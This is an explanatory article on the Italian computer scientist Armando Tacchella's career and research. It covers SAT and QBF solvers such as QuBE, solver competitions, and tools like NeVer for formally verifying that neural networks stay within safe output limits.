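# Armando Tacchella: From Automated Reasoning to the Verification of Neural Networks and Robots

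## Education, career and present position at Genoa

Armando Tacchella is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at the University of Genoa, where he earned both of his degrees. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case covered, instead of testing some cases. He first wrote programs that decide logical formulas. Intel used one of them to check parts of the Pentium 4 processor, and another, QuBE, handled a harder kind of formula. In 2010 he and Luca Pulina, his former doctoral student, applied the same sort of reasoning to neural networks with NeVer, a tool designed to prove that a network's output stays within fixed limits. Much of his later work concerns robots, including robots that learn.

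### Formal verification, SAT and solvers

A small example shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose a goods lift has a safety interlock, and three statements describe it at any moment, each of them true or false: *b*, someone is pressing the button; *c*, the door is closed; *m*, the motor is running. The designer wires the motor to run exactly when someone is pressing the button and the door is closed. The requirement is that the motor never runs with the door open. To verify this, an engineer writes the design and a violation of the requirement into one formula:

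(*m* ↔ (*b* ∧ *c*)) ∧ *m* ∧ ¬*c*

Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The engineer then asks whether any assignment of true and false to the three letters makes the whole formula true, which is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT. No assignment works in this case, because the last two parts force *m* to be true and *c* to be false, but the first part forces *m* to be false if *c* is false. A lift built to this design therefore cannot run with its door open.

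If the designer had written "or" instead of "and", the formula would have a solution in which *b* is true, *c* is false and *m* is true. That solution is a counterexample, from which the engineer can see exactly how the design goes wrong. The motor runs when someone presses the button with the door open.

A solver is a program that decides formulas of a given logic. A formula with three variables can be checked by hand in a table with eight rows, but with 300 variables the table would have about 2 × 10^90 rows, so a solver needs a faster method. In the classic design, it picks a value for one variable, works out what that value forces elsewhere, and goes back to try the other value when it reaches a contradiction. The resulting proof covers only what the formula describes. If the door sensor on the real lift sticks, or if the engineer wrote down the wrong requirement, the lift may not be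 safe even though the proof still holds.

### Degrees and posts

Tacchella's *curriculum vitae*, on the university's website, lists both his theses. He wrote the first, on decision procedures for classical modal logics, for his *laurea* in computer engineering (a degree equivalent to a master's), which he received in 1997 with full marks and honours. A decision procedure is the method a solver carries out. Modal logics add operators such as "necessarily" and "possibly" to plain true/false logic, which makes them useful for describing what must happen or what an agent knows. He received his doctorate in electronic and computer engineering in 2001, with a thesis on SAT-based decision procedures for knowledge representation and formal verification. Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that deals with writing facts and concepts in a form a program can reason about.

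The two theses were closely related, as Tacchella was already using SAT tools in the research on modal logics when he began developing SAT solvers in their own right in 1999. He spent part of 2000 at Intel's development centre in Haifa and held a research fellowship at Rice University in Houston in 2001, where he worked on verification and automated reasoning for hardware and software.

He has spent the rest of his career at Genoa. From 2002 to 2005 he held fixed-term research posts supporting several AI projects. He became associate professor in 2005 and full professor in 2020. Between 2016 and 2020 he also taught computing courses for Iso Sistemi, a Genoa company.

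Tacchella's papers give two department names, DIST (Department of Informatics, Systems and Telematics) and DIBRIS (Department of Informatics, Bioengineering, Robotics and Systems Engineering). The names differ because the university reorganised, not because he changed jobs. According to a colleague's CV on the University of Genoa website, the colleague sat on DIST's board until 31 October 2012 and then on the DIBRIS board.

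In 2007 the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence gave Tacchella its Marco Somalvico prize for the best young Italian researcher in AI. He was then known for his work on solvers, and his first neural-network papers came three years later. The award is mentioned in the biographical note to Luke Muehlhauser's interview with him, *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*.

### Publications and collaborators

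On 9 January 2026, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 151 entries for Armando Tacchella: 28 journal papers, 104 conference papers, 2 book chapters, 2 edited volumes and 15 preprints. The number of distinct works is lower, because nine of the preprints have the same titles as other listed papers. Tacchella is the sole author of only two entries, which both date from before the doctorate and are about the same solver for modal logics.

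Enrico Giunchiglia was Tacchella's main early co-author, sharing 27 of the 31 publications listed up to the end of 2004. The earliest of these, from 1998, compares decision procedures for modal logics and was also co-written by Fausto Giunchiglia and Roberto Sebastiani. Tacchella returned to the subject of his 1997 thesis when he and Sebastiani wrote the chapter on modal and description logics for the *Handbook of Satisfiability*, first in 2009 and again for the 2021 edition. Moshe Vardi of Rice University co-wrote two papers with Tacchella in 2001.

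Massimo Narizzano joined in 2001, the year of the first QuBE paper. QuBE decides whether quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) are true. In these formulas, each true/false variable has a "for all" or "there exists" attached. Narizzano and Tacchella then spent years organising public comparisons of QBF solvers. Their later joint papers cover testing embedded software and checking sets of written requirements for contradictions.

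Luca Pulina has been Tacchella's most constant collaborator. dblp lists 55 entries with both names from 2006 to 2024, more than a third of Tacchella's total. According to Pulina's *Curriculum Vitae*, Pulina was a doctoral student at Genoa from 2006 to 2008 and a postdoctoral fellow there until February 2011, then moved to the University of Sassari as assistant professor in 2011, becoming associate professor in 2017 and full professor in December 2021. The first neural-network verification paper thus dates from near the end of Pulina's time at Genoa. Pulina now directs a laboratory for artificial intelligence and formal methods at Sassari.

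Tacchella's work on robots came through the Italian Institute of Technology, which is separate from the university. Giorgio Metta and Lorenzo Natale first appear as his co-authors in 2010, on two papers about safe learning. Metta's joint papers with Tacchella run to 2014. Natale's continue to 2025, when the two of them and several colleagues published work on generating and monitoring the software that decides what a robot does next. Metta and Natale also each co-supervised a doctoral student with Tacchella.

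Tacchella lists thirteen doctoral students in all:

| Student | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anahì Balbi | 2006–2008 | Inferring diagnostic rules for railway vehicles |
| Cristiano Ghersi | 2006–2008 | Diagnosing railway vehicles with ontologies (formal vocabularies of concepts and their relations) |
| Luca Pulina | 2006–2008 | QBF solvers and their experimental evaluation; verification of cyber-physical systems (physical equipment under software control) |
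| Claudia Peschiera | 2008–2010 | QBF solvers |
| Matteo Casu | 2009–2011 | Knowledge representation with ontologies |
| Ali Khalili | 2010–2013 | Inferring models of systems whose inner workings are hidden (with Natale) |
| Shashank Pathak | 2012–2014 | Machine learning under safety constraints, for humanoid robots (with Metta) |
| Giuseppe Cicala | 2012–2014 | Modelling and reasoning for cyber-physical systems |
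| Marco Oreggia | 2014–2016 | Teaching methods for computer engineering |
| Francesco Leofante | 2016–2019 | Reliability of autonomous agents; optimal planning with solvers |
| Marco Menapace | 2017–2019 | Automated design of complex systems |
| Dario Guidotti | 2018–2021 | Verification of neural networks |
| Stefano Demarchi | from 2019 | Solvers for automated design and for verifying neural networks |

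A good part of this output, including the railway projects, is applied engineering with no link to neural networks. Menapace and Demarchi, for instance, worked with Tacchella on programs that design lifts automatically.

Leofante, Guidotti and Demarchi matter most for the later research. Leofante took a joint doctorate with the University of Aachen, and wrote papers with Tacchella and Erika Ábrahám of Aachen on planning for fleets of robots in factories, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. He also worked with Guidotti on neural networks, including ways to repair a network so that it meets a requirement it had failed. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella described a new version of NeVer in 2020, and Demarchi was the first author of the 2024 journal paper on it. Enrico Giunchiglia, an earlier co-author, worked with Tacchella again in 2020 and 2023, this time on optimal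 planning, which looks for the plan with the lowest cost.

### Present position

There is no sign of a change of post during 2026. In July the University of Genoa's research archive still listed him in DIBRIS on its page *TACCHELLA, ARMANDO*, and he is teaching in the 2026/27 academic year.

One of the courses, Algorithms and Computation, is worth 12 credits and is for second-year undergraduates in computer engineering. Tacchella teaches the theory module and, according to the University of Genoa course page, chairs the exam board. The other board members are Narizzano and Enrico Giunchiglia, with whom he built QuBE a quarter of a century ago. According to the university's syllabus, the theory module starts with deductive logic and proof, then covers finite automata, Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) and the limits of what programs can compute. It also covers backtracking,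 the search method used by classic SAT solvers, which tries a choice and goes back if it fails. Students on a master's course in philosophy can also take the module. In the laboratory half, students work in C++ and each complete a project, such as an interpreter for a small programming language, that counts for a quarter of the mark.

The other course is Artificial Intelligence for Robotics, worth 10 credits, in the first year of the master's in robotics engineering. Tacchella teaches it with Fulvio Mastrogiovanni. The University of Genoa describes its subject as deductive AI, with an emphasis on knowledge representation and planning. Deductive systems draw conclusions from explicit statements rather than learning patterns from data.

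Tacchella also sits on the teaching boards of two doctoral programmes, one of which is the national doctorate in Robotics and Intelligent Machines (DRIM). According to DRIM's *Student's Handbook* (2026), the programme has seven branches, host institutions across Italy and a coordinator at Genoa, and students normally spend at least six months at a research institution abroad. Natale is one of the coordinators of the branch on hostile and unstructured environments.

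The other doctorate, in Security, Risk and Vulnerability, is broader. Its students learn the theory and practice of security and risk management, according to the CIMA Foundation's *PhD in Security, Risk and Vulnerability*. Tacchella offers two research topics there, both under AI and formal methods. The University of Genoa's page for one adds automated reasoning and computational learning as keywords, and its page for the other pairs automated reasoning with robotics.

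## Deciding logical formulas: SAT solvers, QuBE and the solver competitions

### Backtracking, backjumping and learning

The SAT solvers Tacchella helped write descend from the backtracking procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962. It works on a formula written as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". After each guess at a variable's value, the solver looks for clauses in which every item is false except one that has no value yet. That item must be true, so the solver sets it without guessing and looks again. When a clause comes out false, the solver backtracks to its latest guess.

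Take a formula that contains these four clauses, along with others about a variable *b*:

(¬*a* ∨ ¬*c* ∨ *d*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ ¬*c* ∨ ¬*d*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ *c* ∨ *d*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ *c* ∨ ¬*d*)

Suppose the solver guesses that *a*, *b* and *c* are true, in that order. The first clause forces *d* to be true, which makes the second clause false. If the solver then tries *c* false, the third clause forces *d* to be true, which makes the fourth clause false. Plain backtracking then changes *b* and runs into both failures again, although *b* appears in none of the four clauses. With twenty such variables between *a* and *c*, it could repeat the same work about a million times.

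Backjumping avoids this. The solver keeps track of the guesses that caused each failure, and once both values of *c* have failed, it goes straight back to *a*. With learning, the solver also records the cause. The first two clauses imply (¬*a* ∨ ¬*c*) and the last two imply (¬*a* ∨ *c*). Together these imply that *a* is false, which the solver adds to the formula. If it had guessed other variables before *a*, it can now change those guesses without trying *a* true again.

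Both techniques came from research on constraint problems, and other groups' SAT solvers (GRASP, RELSAT and SATO) already had them when Tacchella began writing SAT solvers in 1999.

### SIMO and the Pentium 4

The first Genoa solver was SIM, a library in C that Tacchella wrote with Enrico Giunchiglia, Marco Maratea and Davide Zambonin. It kept each search technique in a separate module so users could combine them. SIMO was a version in C++. According to Tacchella's CV, he built SIMO into Intel's in-house verification system during his stay in Haifa in 2000, and Intel then gave him a three-year grant for work on similar tools.

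The published account of this work is by Copty, Fix and colleagues (2001), in *Benefits of Bounded Model Checking at an Industrial Setting*, a team from Intel, Genoa and Rice. Their checker, Thunder, translated a circuit and a requirement into a formula and passed it to SIMO. A processor changes state at every clock cycle, so a formula about a single moment, like the one for the goods lift, is not enough. Thunder instead described a run of *k* steps:

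*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ))

Here *I* describes the circuit's possible starting states, *T* holds between two states if the circuit can go from the first to the second in one step, and *P* is the requirement. A solution is a run in which the circuit breaks the requirement within *k* steps. If there is no solution, the circuit is safe for *k* steps, but it could still fail at step *k* + 1. This method, called bounded model checking, is therefore mainly a way of finding bugs.

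Much of the team's effort went into the rule for choosing the next variable to guess. They compared several rules on 26 test cases from real designs, with a limit of three hours per case. A popular rule called Moms, which picks the variable that occurs most often in two-item clauses, ran out of time on six cases. The Unit rule tries both values of every open variable and counts how many other values each one forces. Each guess takes longer but is better informed, and Unit ran out of time on only one case. The fastest rule overall was a new one, Unirel2, which runs the same trials only on variables from the original circuit and skips the many auxiliary variables added by the translation into clauses.

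The team then compared Thunder with Forecast, Intel's older checker. Forecast stores sets of circuit states as binary decision diagrams, graphs whose size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Finding a good order took expert work. On 17 circuits, with both tools at their default settings, Thunder solved 14 and Forecast solved 10. Thunder was faster on all ten that Forecast solved, including one that took Thunder 1.9 seconds and Forecast 6,189 seconds.

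Expert tuning removed most of that lead. Tuned Forecast solved all 17 circuits. Thunder, still at its default setting, was faster on eight, slower on six and timed out on three, one of which tuned Forecast solved in only 16 seconds. The choice of circuits favoured Forecast, because most came from its own test collection and Intel's engineers already knew settings that worked. SIMO therefore mainly saved engineers the work of tuning, while giving comparable speed on most circuits.

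Thunder could also handle larger designs than Forecast. Engineers usually had to reduce a circuit by hand before Forecast could handle it. Copty and colleagues gave Thunder the unreduced circuits, including real Pentium 4 designs with over 1,000 model variables. One circuit, with 6,832 inputs and memory elements, became a formula with 121,786 variables, which Thunder solved in under ten minutes. Thunder could not handle another with 17,262 inputs and memory elements. Copty and colleagues give no Forecast times for this group because they considered the circuits far beyond its capacity.

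The developers of NuSMV, a model checker built at a research institute in Trento, also took an interest in the results. SIM became part of the official NuSMV distribution in 2001 and also served as a module in the planning program C-plan.

### Quantified formulas and their difficulty

In the quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) that QuBE decides, the order of "for all" and "there exists" matters. If *x* and *y* are true/false variables, setting both to true solves the SAT problem "*x* equals *y*". The QBF "for all *y* there is an *x* such that *x* equals *y*" is also true, because *x* can take whatever value *y* has. But "there is an *x* such that for all *y*, *x* equals *y*" is false, because *x* must be fixed first and no single value equals both true and false.

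This makes QBF well suited to problems with an opponent or an unknown. A planner may need a sequence of actions that works for all starting conditions, which SAT cannot express directly without listing the conditions one by one. Giunchiglia, Narizzano and Tacchella (2001) introduced their solver in *QUBE* and named planning, reasoning about knowledge and abduction (finding explanations for observations) among its uses.

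SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every other problem with this property. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Researchers had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that even 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three items, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in the language Lean. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that is still below exponential.

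The new algorithm doesn't help practical solvers. Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. It also works only on formulas without "for all".

QBF is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Those problems include everything in NP, and most researchers expect QBF to be harder than SAT in the worst case.

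### How QuBE searches

QuBE extends the 1962 procedure to formulas with quantifiers, working through the variables from the outermost quantifier inwards. The rest of the formula has to be true for at least one value of a "there exists" variable and for both values of a "for all" variable.

Written as clauses, "*x* equals *y*" is (*x* ∨ ¬*y*) ∧ (¬*x* ∨ *y*). If "for all *y*" comes first, QuBE sets *y* to true, and the first clause forces *x* to be true. It then has to try *y* false, which forces *x* to be false. Every clause holds in both cases, so the formula is true. If "there is an *x*" comes first, QuBE sets *x* to true and is left with a clause that contains only *y*, which counts as a failure at once because *y* must be allowed to take either value. Setting *x* to false leaves a clause with only ¬*y*, which fails in the same way, so the formula is false.

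A SAT solver can stop at the first solution, but QuBE may then have to return to a "for all" variable and try its other value. It therefore backs up after successes as well as failures, and can waste time on both. Conflict-directed backjumping reduces the waste after failures by skipping "there exists" choices that did not contribute to them. Solution-directed backjumping skips "for all" choices that made no difference to a success. If the other variables' values already make every clause true, flipping such a variable would only lead to the same solution again. Giunchiglia, Narizzano and Tacchella presented the first algorithm to do both for QBF in *Backjumping for Quantified Boolean Logic satisfiability* (2003).

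QuBE's learning also has two parts. It records "nogoods", which describe combinations of values that make the formula false, and "goods", which describe combinations that make it true. The two have to be stored separately because a nogood is added to the original clauses with "and", as another condition that must hold, while a good is added with "or", as another way for the formula to be true.

*Clause/Term Resolution and Learning in the Evaluation of Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Giunchiglia, Narizzano and Tacchella, 2006) gives an example in which "there exists *x*₁" comes first and "for all *y*" second. Under the first value of *x*₁, QuBE finds a solution that depends only on the value of *y* and records it as a "good". When QuBE later tries the other value of *x*₁, the good shows that this value of *y* succeeds, so QuBE tests only the opposite one.

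The paper also explains why such shortcuts are safe. It proves that the solver's search corresponds to a formal proof that the formula is true or false, built by combining clauses and goods in fixed ways. QuBE learns lines of that proof, so adding them cannot change the answer.

The number of failures and solutions can grow exponentially, so recording them all could fill the memory. QuBE stores at most one item for each failure or solution, and every 5,000 search steps it deletes the irrelevant items, which are those with more than 20 variables that have no value at that point.

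### How much learning helped

Learning for QBF was new when Giunchiglia, Narizzano and Tacchella first tested it in QuBE, in *Learning for Quantified Boolean Logic Satisfiability* (2002). Reinhold Letz, and separately Lintao Zhang and Sharad Malik, published similar techniques in the same year. The 2006 paper has the fullest measurements, made on 450 formulas with a limit of 900 seconds each. A quarter of the formulas came from hardware verification and the rest from planning.

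The baseline was QuBE with both kinds of backjumping but no learning. With learning, QuBE solved 16 formulas that the baseline could not, and failed on one that the baseline solved. Among the formulas that both versions solved, learning made QuBE at least ten times faster on 39 and never made it ten or more times slower. On a few formulas, learning took more time than it saved.

This comparison has a flaw, which Giunchiglia and colleagues point out themselves. QuBE also uses what it learns to decide which variable to try next, so switching learning off damages the choice of variables too. They therefore ran a second test in which QuBE chose variables at random, with five runs per formula, and took the middle result. This also let them test goods and nogoods separately:

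| What QuBE recorded | Formulas unsolved, out of 450 |
|---|---|
| Goods and nogoods | 89 |
| Goods only | 101 |
| Nogoods only | 107 |
| Neither | 108 |

Learning only goods or only nogoods helped little or moderately, and learning both helped most. Goods helped more than nogoods on these formulas. This is surprising because Ian Gent and Andrew Rowley had reported poor results for learning from solutions in 2004, but they used a different solver and different test formulas, so the two findings do not directly conflict. The paper leaves out QuBE with plain backtracking as uncompetitive, so these experiments measure only what learning adds to backjumping.

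### QBFLIB, QBFEVAL and AQME

Results like these depend on the choice of formulas. Tacchella co-founded QBFLIB, a public collection of QBF problems for testing solvers. From 2003 he also helped to organise QBFEVAL, a series of evaluations in which many solvers run on the same formulas. The first three evaluations had no winners, and according to QBFLIB the event became a competition in 2006.

The organisers also entered their own solvers, which made the rules important. *Designing a solver competition* describes how Peschiera, Pulina and Tacchella ran the 2010 event. They had more than 15,000 formulas to draw on. For the main track, they grouped candidates by structure, sampled from each group and added a newly submitted set, for a total of 568 formulas. No entrant could have supplied more than a tenth of the formulas. The organisers also shuffled the variables and clauses, and three researchers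 from outside the team acted as judges.

One entry was AQME, by Pulina and Tacchella, which combines several existing solvers, including QuBE, and has no search method of its own. It uses machine learning to predict which solver is most likely to solve a formula, based on features such as the number of variables and the pattern of quantifiers. If the chosen solver does badly, AQME can try another and update its selection rule.

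AQME solved the most formulas in 2010, 434 of the 568, although its component solvers were about four years old. It came third, behind two versions of DepQBF, a solver by Florian Lonsing, which solved 370 and 356. The scoring system penalised slow answers, and AQME lost time on easy formulas because it had to choose a solver before starting.

The new version of QuBE, which Giunchiglia, Narizzano and Paolo Marin had entered without Tacchella, solved 410 formulas. The organisers excluded it and its two variants because their answers on a handful of formulas conflicted with other solvers' answers or with the expected result. They acknowledged that a mistake may go unnoticed if only one solver can handle a formula and nobody knows the right answer in advance. This matters for verification, where a solver that wrongly reports "no counterexample" would let a faulty design through.

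By this point Peschiera and colleagues considered QBF solvers mature and dependable enough to have real potential for applications. They thought the field lacked a "killer application", a practical problem on which QBF clearly beats SAT solvers or decision diagrams.

### Old and new solvers compared

Competitions mostly compare the latest solvers with one another, so they are a poor guide to long-term progress. In *An Empirical Perspective on Ten Years of QBF Solving*, Marin, Narizzano, Tacchella and colleagues ran six older solvers and three recent prize-winners on 276 formulas from a 2014 event, allowing ten minutes per formula. Older solvers took the first three places. AIGSolve, from a group in Germany, solved 116 formulas, QuBE 106 and AQME 97. The best recent solvers, GhostQ and DepQBF, solved 91 and 88. Together, the six older solvers solved 185 formulas and the three recent ones 142.

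Older solvers outnumbered recent ones two to one, which favours them in the combined count, and several of the authors had written tools in that older group. The ranking also changed with the type of problem. Of 104 formulas about reductions between computational problems, the recent solver RAReQS solved 75 and QuBE solved 39. A longer study, *Twelve years of QBF evaluations*, likewise found no solver that was clearly best across all kinds of formula, and many formulas that had been hard in early evaluations were still hard. Simplifying a formula before solving it helped only in some combinations of solver and formula.

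These findings support the idea behind AQME, since choosing between solvers is worthwhile when none dominates. In the same experiments, AQME did best on a set of circuit-testing problems, partly by running a solver from 2000.

QBFEVAL lapsed after 2010, and Pulina and Seidl report in *The 2016 and 2017 QBF Solvers Evaluations (QBFEVAL’16 and QBFEVAL’17)* that it resumed in 2016. By then, QuBE's main techniques had spread beyond Genoa, as DepQBF also backjumps from both conflicts and solutions. But CISPA's *CAQE*, which takes a different approach, won the track for formulas in standard clause form in both 2017 and 2018. It splits a formula by its quantifiers, proposes values for each part and uses the failures to refine its next proposals. These results are too old to show how QuBE's approach ranks among the solvers of 2025 and 2026.

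## Proving that a neural network stays within safe limits

SAT and QBF solvers work on formulas whose variables are true or false, but a neural network calculates with real numbers. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs roughly match a set of examples, so the network may still behave badly on inputs that nobody tried. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) showed how a solver could prove one kind of safety requirement, that the output never leaves a fixed range. Their examples included the reach of an industrial robot and the dose of a drug.

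They worked with multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each layer feeds the next. Theirs had one hidden layer between the inputs and a single output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through the logistic function, *σ*(*r*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of these results plus another constant. A network *ν* is safe if every allowed input gives an output between two limits:

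for every *x* in *I*, *ν*(*x*) ∈ [*l*, *h*]

Here *I* is the set of allowed inputs, each with a lower and upper bound. Testing cannot prove this property because even a small range contains infinitely many inputs.

### Replacing the curve with boxes

The logistic function contains an exponential, and the theories that cover such functions are undecidable, so no program can settle every formula in them. Pulina and Tacchella therefore checked an abstraction of the network, a simpler model that covers everything the real network can do and possibly more. If the abstraction stays within the limits, so does the network.

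The abstraction relies on the fact that the curve is never steeper than 1/4, its slope at zero. Over a step of length *p*, it can therefore rise by at most *p*/4:

0 ≤ *σ*(*x* + *p*) − *σ*(*x*) ≤ *p*/4

A series of boxes covers the curve, one for each step of length *p* along the horizontal axis. The bottom of each box is the curve's value at the start of the step, and the box is *p*/4 high, so the curve stays inside it. Where the curve comes within *p*/4 of 0 or 1, the box extends to that value. The solver now only has to choose between boxes and do linear arithmetic. An SMT solver can do this because it handles formulas that combine true/false logic with a theory such as linear arithmetic. Pulina and Tacchella used one called HySAT.

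Their tool, NeVer, runs a loop:

1. Build the abstraction for the current value of *p*.
2. Ask HySAT for an input that could take the abstract output outside [*l*, *h*]. If there is none, the network is safe.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on that input. If the real output is also outside the limits, the network is unsafe.
4. If the real output is within the limits, the counterexample is spurious. Make *p* smaller and start again.

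A single neuron illustrates the loop. Suppose its input lies between −2 and 2 and its output must stay within [0.1, 0.9]. The true outputs run from about 0.119 to 0.881, so the neuron is safe. With *p* = 0.5, each box is 0.125 high. At an input of 2 the curve is less than 0.125 below 1, so the last box reaches 1, and the solver can return an input near 2 as a counterexample. The real neuron outputs about 0.88 there, so the counterexample is spurious. With *p* = 0.05, each box is 0.0125 high. The boxes then span 0.119 to about 0.893, which proves that the neuron is safe.

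In NeVer, a counterexample only triggers the refinement, which shrinks the boxes for every neuron at once. Many other abstraction methods also use the counterexample to choose which part of the model to refine.

### The robot-arm experiment

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network for the PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six joints. The network used the joint angles to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden neurons and 25 adjustable numbers. A simulator produced the 141 training examples, and in every one the tip was within 0.35 m of the centre. The network's typical error on examples left out of training was 2.4 cm, which would normally count as very good.

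The network still failed the safety check, because NeVer found joint angles for which it predicted a position outside the desired range of ±0.35 m. NeVer then found such angles for ±0.45 m and ±0.55 m. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 m, 64% wider than desired. For that proof, NeVer started from *p* = 0.5 and divided *p* by 1.1 after each spurious counterexample, finishing in 11 rounds of the loop and about six seconds.

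Starting with a finer abstraction would have been much slower. The wider range of ±0.65 m needs only one round, so it shows what a single check costs at each level of precision:

| *p* | Variables in the formula | Clauses | HySAT's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

### Repairing the network

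A spurious counterexample is an input at which a slightly less precise version of the network would break the limits, although the real network does not. Pulina and Tacchella guessed that such inputs also mark weak spots in the real network, and that training on them, which they called repair, would help.

They first did it by hand, using the simulator to find the correct answer for one spurious counterexample and retraining the network with that example added. NeVer could then prove a range of ±0.4 m. When they trained ten networks with one random example added instead, the proved ranges ran from ±0.47 m to ±0.6 m. Adding a second counterexample narrowed the range to ±0.355 m, while the best of another ten random additions gave ±0.4 m.

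In practice a simulator may not be available, so the automatic version labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output and retrains the network inside the loop. It proved a range of ±0.45 m in about three seconds.

The comparison with random examples is good evidence that spurious counterexamples are useful, though it comes from one small network. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the effect, and they found that adding an example could also make a previously proved range unprovable. The automatic labels can also be badly wrong. At the first counterexample in the manual experiment, the network predicted 0.484 m and the correct value was 0.17 m. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the repaired networks, which matters because a network that always output 0 would pass all these safety checks.

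Pulina and Tacchella wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously investigated "formal verification of a functional Machine Learning technique". In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey written with Leofante and Narodytska, they compared their work with a 2001 paper by R. R. Zakrzewski. That paper presented an analytical method for verifying a network's accuracy, but no algorithm for doing so automatically.

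### Kuper's objections

In *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), the computer scientist Lindsey Kuper found the method promising and raised four objections.

The first problem was size. The experiment used three hidden neurons and 141 examples, whereas a beginner's tutorial might use hundreds of neurons and 60,000 images. Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 follow-up, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*, did not solve this problem. According to Leofante and colleagues, both early papers dealt with tens of neurons at most, and their encoding "hardly scales" to modern networks.

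Progress came largely from other groups and from a different kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is two straight lines, so a solver can treat it exactly with linear arithmetic and a choice between two cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used this property in a solver called Reluplex, which they tested on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These networks, with 300 neurons each, have since become a standard test. Kuper joined this research and published a paper with members of the Reluplex team in 2018.

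Kuper also doubted that repair would be practical for networks that take days to train, since NeVer retrains the network after every spurious counterexample. This objection still applies to the 2010 method.

The second objection was that a range check is hardly needed because an engineer can clamp the output, replacing any value above the upper limit with the limit itself. This is a fair criticism, but a clamp only hides the error. In the example above, it would turn 0.484 m into 0.35 m, which is still 18 cm from the correct position.

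Kuper noticed that the follow-up paper had a more demanding property called local safety. Roughly, it requires that inputs close to a training example produce outputs close to that example's output. A clamp cannot guarantee this, because two outputs can both be within the permitted range and still be far apart.

Kuper's third point was that the arm's position follows from its joint angles by ordinary geometry, so there was no need to learn it. Kuper acknowledged that the follow-up paper used a harder problem, which was to predict the forces and torques inside the arm from the positions and speeds of its joints. Later test problems include some for which nobody has a formula. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate from sensor readings how much useful life an aircraft component has left. Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The 5th International Verification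 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that four verifiers settled all 62 questions about these networks.

The last objection was that a range makes sense for a network that predicts a number, but not for one that decides whether a picture shows a pizza. Kuper suggested that something like local safety might be a starting point, and researchers did take that approach. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. It is robust around a given picture if the same class keeps the highest score for every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount *ε*. Checking this again means comparing outputs for all inputs in a range, so verifiers can handle it in much the same way. Robustness matters in practice because researchers discovered in the 2010s that changes too small to see could make accurate classifiers give wrong answers.

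### From NeVer to NeVer2

In 2018, Leofante and colleagues classified the existing methods by the property they prove. Most dealt with invariance, which means that inputs satisfying one condition always give outputs satisfying another, as in the 2010 range check. Very few dealt with invertibility (which inputs could produce a given output) or equivalence (whether two networks always agree). Proving equivalence would be useful when replacing a large network with a small one to save memory and energy.

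The survey also found that most research groups used their own test problems, which made the methods hard to compare. It recommended common file formats and a shared library of benchmarks. Tacchella had already helped set up such a library for QBF solvers, and much of his group's later work on networks followed these recommendations.

Another idea in the survey was to make the networks smaller. In 2020 Guidotti, Leofante, Pulina and Tacchella worked on pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little, so that the verifier has less to analyse. NeVer 2.0 dates from the same year. In 2021 Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella published pyNeVer, a Python library for training and verifying networks.

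VNN-LIB is the common format for requirements. Demarchi, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella described it in 2023, together with CoCoNet, a tool for converting networks between file formats. One file holds the network in the widely used ONNX format, and a VNN-LIB file describes a violation, as in the goods-lift example. For the robot arm, the VNN-LIB file would list the bounds on the six joint angles and state that the output is below −0.35 or above 0.35. If no input satisfies these conditions, the network is safe.

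VNN-LIB became the de facto standard, but it has serious gaps. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that it can refer to only one network at a time, so it cannot directly state that two networks are equivalent. It also had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning, and a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025.

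NeVer2, the 2024 version, adds a graphical interface to pyNeVer. According to Brix and colleagues, it handles only ReLU networks in which each layer feeds the next. It still works by abstraction and refinement, but refines one neuron at a time. It first calculates bounds on each neuron's total input. If the input is always positive or always negative, the neuron's graph is a straight line over that range and needs no approximation. If the input can be either, for example anywhere from −1 to 2, the neuron is "unstable", and NeVer2 encloses its bent graph in a region with straight edges.

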